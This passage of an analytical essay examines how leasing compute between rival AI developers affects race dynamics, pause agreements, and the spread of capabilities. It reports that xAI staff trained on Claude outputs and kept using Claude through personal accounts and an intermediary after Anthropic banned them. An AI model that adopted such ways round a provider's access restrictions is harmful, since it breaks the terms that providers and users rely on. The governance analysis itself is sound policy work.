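In their models of the race, Armstrong and colleagues assign each team's capability at random, while Jensen and colleagues let an outsider who wants safety set the price of compute, at which each developer can buy as much as it likes. SpaceX is itself a competitor, sets its price to make money, and can't use a chip for Grok while Anthropic is using it. By renting out compute, SpaceX therefore partly decides how large the gap between the competitors will be.

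A developer that rents compute to a rival also loses less if the rival wins than the models assume. Future rent from Anthropic gives SpaceX less reason to want to beat it, because that rent depends on Anthropic staying in business. Owning shares in a rival has a similar effect, but rent already collected does not. Suppose Google were just behind Anthropic and owned 15% of it. Anthropic's success would then be worth 0.15 to Google instead of nothing, which lowers e from 1 to 0.85. With a lead of 0.2, Anthropic could raise its safety from 0.20 to about 0.24. If Microsoft were just behind OpenAI, its 27% stake would let OpenAI raise its safety to about 0.27 with the same lead. Disaster would still be far more likely than not in both cases.

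Jensen and colleagues also note that developers in their model can't enter or leave the race. With rental, a newcomer can enter by renting a cluster it couldn't build, and a developer that owns a cluster can leave because renting it out earns more than research. In both models, developers are rewarded only at the end of the race, whereas Anthropic earns billions from users during the race and spends much of it on its next model.

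### Rivals that make each other's products

Companies in other industries have supplied their competitors for decades. Mazda built the Ford Probe, which competed with its own MX-6. *Horizontal subcontracting* (Spiegel, 1993) explains such deals by differences between the companies in the cost of making one more unit.

Suppose making q units costs a company q² dollars, so each unit costs more than the one before. If one company makes 6 units and its rival makes 2, they spend 36 + 4 = $40. If each makes 4 instead, they spend 16 + 16 = $32 and can share the $8 they save. Compute fits this pattern well during a shortage. Another chip was extremely expensive for Anthropic, if it could get one at all, while SpaceX could use an idle chip at Colossus 1 at almost no extra cost. In Spiegel's model, identical companies have nothing to save, so they never subcontract merely to reduce competition.

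Subcontracting between rivals can still soften competition. The subcontractor sells less of its own product, because the work has used up its cheapest capacity, and its customer sells more. Total sales may rise or fall. If the subcontractor keeps most of the savings, its customer has little reason to expand, while the subcontractor still holds back. In Spiegel's numerical example, two producers are equally efficient but one is better at selling. If they sign the deal after both have set their sales, total sales fall when the subcontractor keeps more than half of the savings.

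SpaceX seems to have kept a large share of the savings, judging by the rent. Anthropic still expanded its service immediately, because a shortage of machines had limited it more than their cost had. So far the lease looks more like Spiegel's efficient case than a way to restrain sales.

Spiegel also shows that a supplier that is bad enough at selling does best by leaving the market and working only for its rival. An established company can encourage this by offering a potential competitor comfortable work as a supplier. Spiegel suspected Boeing of doing so when it hired three Japanese companies to build 15–20% of the fuselage of a new airliner. Musk's reported instruction to judge chips by the money they earn would push SpaceX toward working only as a supplier.

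At first, however, SpaceX kept competing despite the rent. Eight days after Anthropic announced the lease, xAI released Grok Build, a coding agent meant to catch up with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026).

*Bertrand Competition with Subcontracting* (Kamien, Li and Samet, 1989) models two companies that compete on price for a market, after which the loser can do some of the winner's work. If the loser sets the terms of that work, prices end up higher because losing has become profitable. A developer that rents compute to a rival can set such terms while chips are scarce. Once chips are plentiful, it no longer can, and losing customers to that rival hurts it again.

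Economists usually consider weaker competition harmful to customers. Someone worried about a race might welcome it, but only if it slowed development. If it only raised prices for the same models, developers would have more money to spend on chips.

### A pause that leaves the machines running

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which meant slowing the development of capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea. All of their companies take part in the rental business, so the effect of a pause depends partly on what the paused developer does with its machines.

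Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each use 100 units of compute for training. A stops training, keeps 20 units to serve its existing users, and leases the other 80 to B, the leader, which adds them to its own training.

| Compute used for training | Before | A stops, machines idle | A stops and leases 80 to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 180 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 100 |
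| Total | 300 | 200 | 280 |
| B's share | 33% | 50% | 64% |

With the lease, A's pause cuts training compute by only 7%, instead of a third, and the leader speeds up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that progress at a given level of capability rises with the square root of research compute. On that assumption, B would advance about 34% faster than before A's pause.

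Gan finds that restraint by one developer achieves little even without rental. In his example, three developers each put half their compute into research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure he takes from another group's scenario. If one of them almost stops research, the others cut their research share only to 35%, and the chance falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of what a rule binding all three would achieve. Rental could undo part of it. If renting raises a rival's compute from 100 units to 180, a 35% research share uses 63 units, more than the 50 it used when it put in half.

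If A leased its compute to B, B's longer lead over C might let it take more care, as Armstrong and colleagues would predict. If A leased to C instead, B would face a stronger rival and be less able to take care. So a developer that pauses for safety should care a great deal about who rents its machines.

### What an agreement would have to say about idle machines

An agreement could ban training on leased machines but allow the tenant to serve users with them. That ban alone wouldn't stop the lease from increasing the tenant's training compute. Suppose the tenant uses 60 of its own 100 units for training and 40 for serving users. If it moves its users to the leased machines, it can train on all 100 of its own units, an increase of 67%, without breaking the agreement.

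An agreement would therefore have to limit each developer's total training, wherever it takes place. The limit should be an amount of compute. If it were a percentage of a developer's compute, as in Gan's model, the developer could do more research just by renting more machines. Lower training limits would free more chips, so the parties would have to agree in advance on how those chips may be used.

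Requiring developers to leave their chips switched off during a pause is the simplest rule to describe, but it is expensive to accept. At the June price, SpaceX would give up $15 billion a year by leaving its machines idle instead of renting them to Anthropic. A developer could afford a pause much more easily if it could rent out its spare chips for ordinary use.

Inspectors would have to check idle chips too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an agreement based on a compute threshold would require them to verify all compute above it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that data centres keep a register of what ran on their chips, and that a trusted site repeat parts of the declared work to see whether it matches. Another suggestion, which suits leased machines especially well, is for operators to divide the chips into small groups with slow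 connections between them. Each group could still answer users' requests, but the groups couldn't exchange results fast enough to train a large model together.

The agreement also needs rules for how it ends. If installed compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a developer that pauses for a year resumes with four times as much. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the worry that this unused compute would cause a burst of dangerously fast progress. In the paper's own model, though, early pauses lower the risk because the developer later spends less time at dangerous levels of capability, while pauses that start after about month 13 raise it. Early pauses could also raise the risk if progress becomes disproportionately dangerous as it speeds up.

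A developer that leases its spare chips to other users can still take them back and use them for training. SpaceX could reclaim its chips on 90 days' notice once its leases allow it to give notice. A pause agreement might therefore limit how soon returned chips can be used for training again.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause in AI development between two countries. If one country secretly resumes development, it reaches the frozen frontier sooner if its compute has kept growing, which gives the other less time to respond. In the paper's example, cooperation can last until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved. Companies that rent out compute already measure their customers' electricity and chip use, so they could probably make some of the monitoring cheaper.

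No such terms exist yet. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord has no penalties and doesn't address how fast they develop AI.

### What rental has spread

SpaceX's leases have clearly spread compute, but its value is easy to exaggerate. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by 80% each year, doubling a developer's compute would be worth about five months of better algorithms, and adding 20% would be worth about six weeks. Six weeks matters between close rivals but doesn't make a weak developer strong. SpaceX had hundreds of thousands of GPUs of its own and still fell behind. The comparison slightly understates the value of compute, though, because researchers need chips to discover better algorithms.

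Know-how has mostly passed through closer partnerships, where landlords placed engineers with their tenants and saw some of the tenants' methods. SpaceX tried something similar with another tenant, the coding company Cursor. In April it gave Cursor access to its infrastructure to train Cursor's own model, and got an option to buy the company for $60 billion. Huxiu's *合计700亿美元* (2026) reports that Musk wanted Cursor to help xAI with the later stages of training and the French developer Mistral to help with the first stages, though the talks with Mistral broke down. Cursor's chief executive began visiting xAI's offices often. SpaceX thus used spare compute to attract expertise it lacked, and its published terms with Anthropic contain no exchange that direct.

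One notable case of spread did not involve a lease. *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It*, published by The Information, cited six people involved in xAI's efforts to use Anthropic's technology for its own products. According to Huxiu's fuller account of that report, xAI spent months training its coding models directly on Claude's answers. Anthropic cut off xAI's access in January 2026. Some engineers continued through personal accounts until Anthropic closed them, and two people said xAI also used Claude through an intermediary, Blackbox AI, as late as mid-May.

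By then Anthropic had announced that it was renting Colossus 1. If the account is right, people at the landlord were still getting around Anthropic's ban on using its model after the two companies made their deal. The summaries don't make clear whether this later use was still for training. Musk has separately admitted in court that xAI "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and called this standard in the industry, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*.

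Copying the answers of a rival's model takes little compute. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, that would be 32 billion tokens. A model with 500 billion active parameters would need about 3.2 × 10²² operations to produce them, or about 1/1,900 of the compute used to train it on 20 trillion tokens. The developer copying them still has to build a model that can learn from the answers, but it avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

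Yet copying doesn't seem to have made xAI a leader in coding. Musk admitted in May that it was still behind. The Information reported that xAI's team for the first stage of training had shrunk from more than twenty people to fewer than five, and that an employee had accidentally deleted training data, losing two or three weeks of work. Problems like these can hold a company back even when it has plenty of chips and a rival's answers to copy.

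The leases probably explain only a small part of how capability spreads between developers. They help a developer that already has good researchers but too few chips, which is why they helped Anthropic. Copying helps a weaker developer catch up on particular tasks, and a lease does little to stop it. The partnerships with Microsoft, Google and Amazon spread more kinds of capability than SpaceX's leases, because they can include methods and models as well as computing power.

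### Training or serving users?

Most of the first chips Anthropic rented from SpaceX were probably used to serve users, as Brown said and the higher usage limits suggest. Anthropic clearly needed the extra capacity. Morningstar reported that its core services had recently been available about 99.1% of the time, or almost 80 hours of downtime a year, compared with an industry ideal of about five minutes. A month later, Alderson found that the shortage at busy hours had eased, but the service was still unreliable.

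It's harder to say what Anthropic would have done without the lease. Before May it was limiting how much people could use Claude even though most of its compute spending went to research and development, which suggests it was putting research ahead of customers. If so, the lease mainly let customers use Claude more and freed few chips for training. But if Anthropic would soon have had to take chips from research to avoid losing customers, the lease let it keep those chips in research.

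Serving users also pays for later training. Anthropic's customers provide most of the money for its next contracts, so even a lease used entirely for inference eventually speeds up its research. The October expansion is too large to judge by what happened in May, and the published terms don't limit how Anthropic divides the chips.

### Does rental speed up the race or calm it?

Rental may speed up the race by putting idle chips to use. SpaceX was reportedly getting little use out of its chips, and Anthropic could use many of them immediately. Rental income also lets owners build more data centres, which can increase the total supply of compute.

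*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models laboratories that share compute, data and research. Kapelko estimates that if a laboratory's value normally grows 50% a year, a deal that makes it 5% more valuable brings its AI forward by about five weeks and leaves less time for safety research. He proposes charging the participants a fee equal to the expected extra damage and spending it on safety. In the model, cooperation without the fee makes matters worse.

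Kapelko assumes that both laboratories become more capable. This assumption overstates the effect when the landlord gives up chips it was using, and fits better when the chips were idle. He also assumes that developers rarely cooperate without a broker, because suitable deals are hard to find and negotiate. That assumption is wrong for compute, since SpaceX and Anthropic did not need a broker. A fee charged only when developers use a broker would collect nothing from them.

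*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), by contrast, argues that developers could make the race less intense by working together on safety. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists sharing gains between companies as one possible way to make winning less important. Companies that own shares in the developers they rent compute to already have such an arrangement. Rent also gives SpaceX an income that doesn't depend on Grok, and it may be reluctant to risk that income by breaking an agreement with its largest customer.

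But wanting to keep a rental contract doesn't give a landlord a reason to keep a safety agreement. If Anthropic slowed down and needed fewer chips, SpaceX could lose billions of dollars in rent. It would therefore have a motive to oppose a slowdown, even one that would help Grok catch up. Owning shares in a rival can have the same effect, since investors often value an AI developer for its expected growth. A financial stake in a rival makes a developer less eager to beat it, but can also make the developer want the rival to move faster.

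The published leases have probably sped up the race slightly, because they moved chips from a developer that was using them badly to one that could use them well, when Anthropic couldn't easily have replaced them. They would calm the race only if SpaceX gave up its own ambitions, which it hasn't done, or if the companies agreed to limit training and used the leases to enforce the limit. The published terms include no such arrangement, but a landlord could, for example, promise not to supply extra compute to a tenant that exceeded an agreed amount, and accept the same limit on its own machines.
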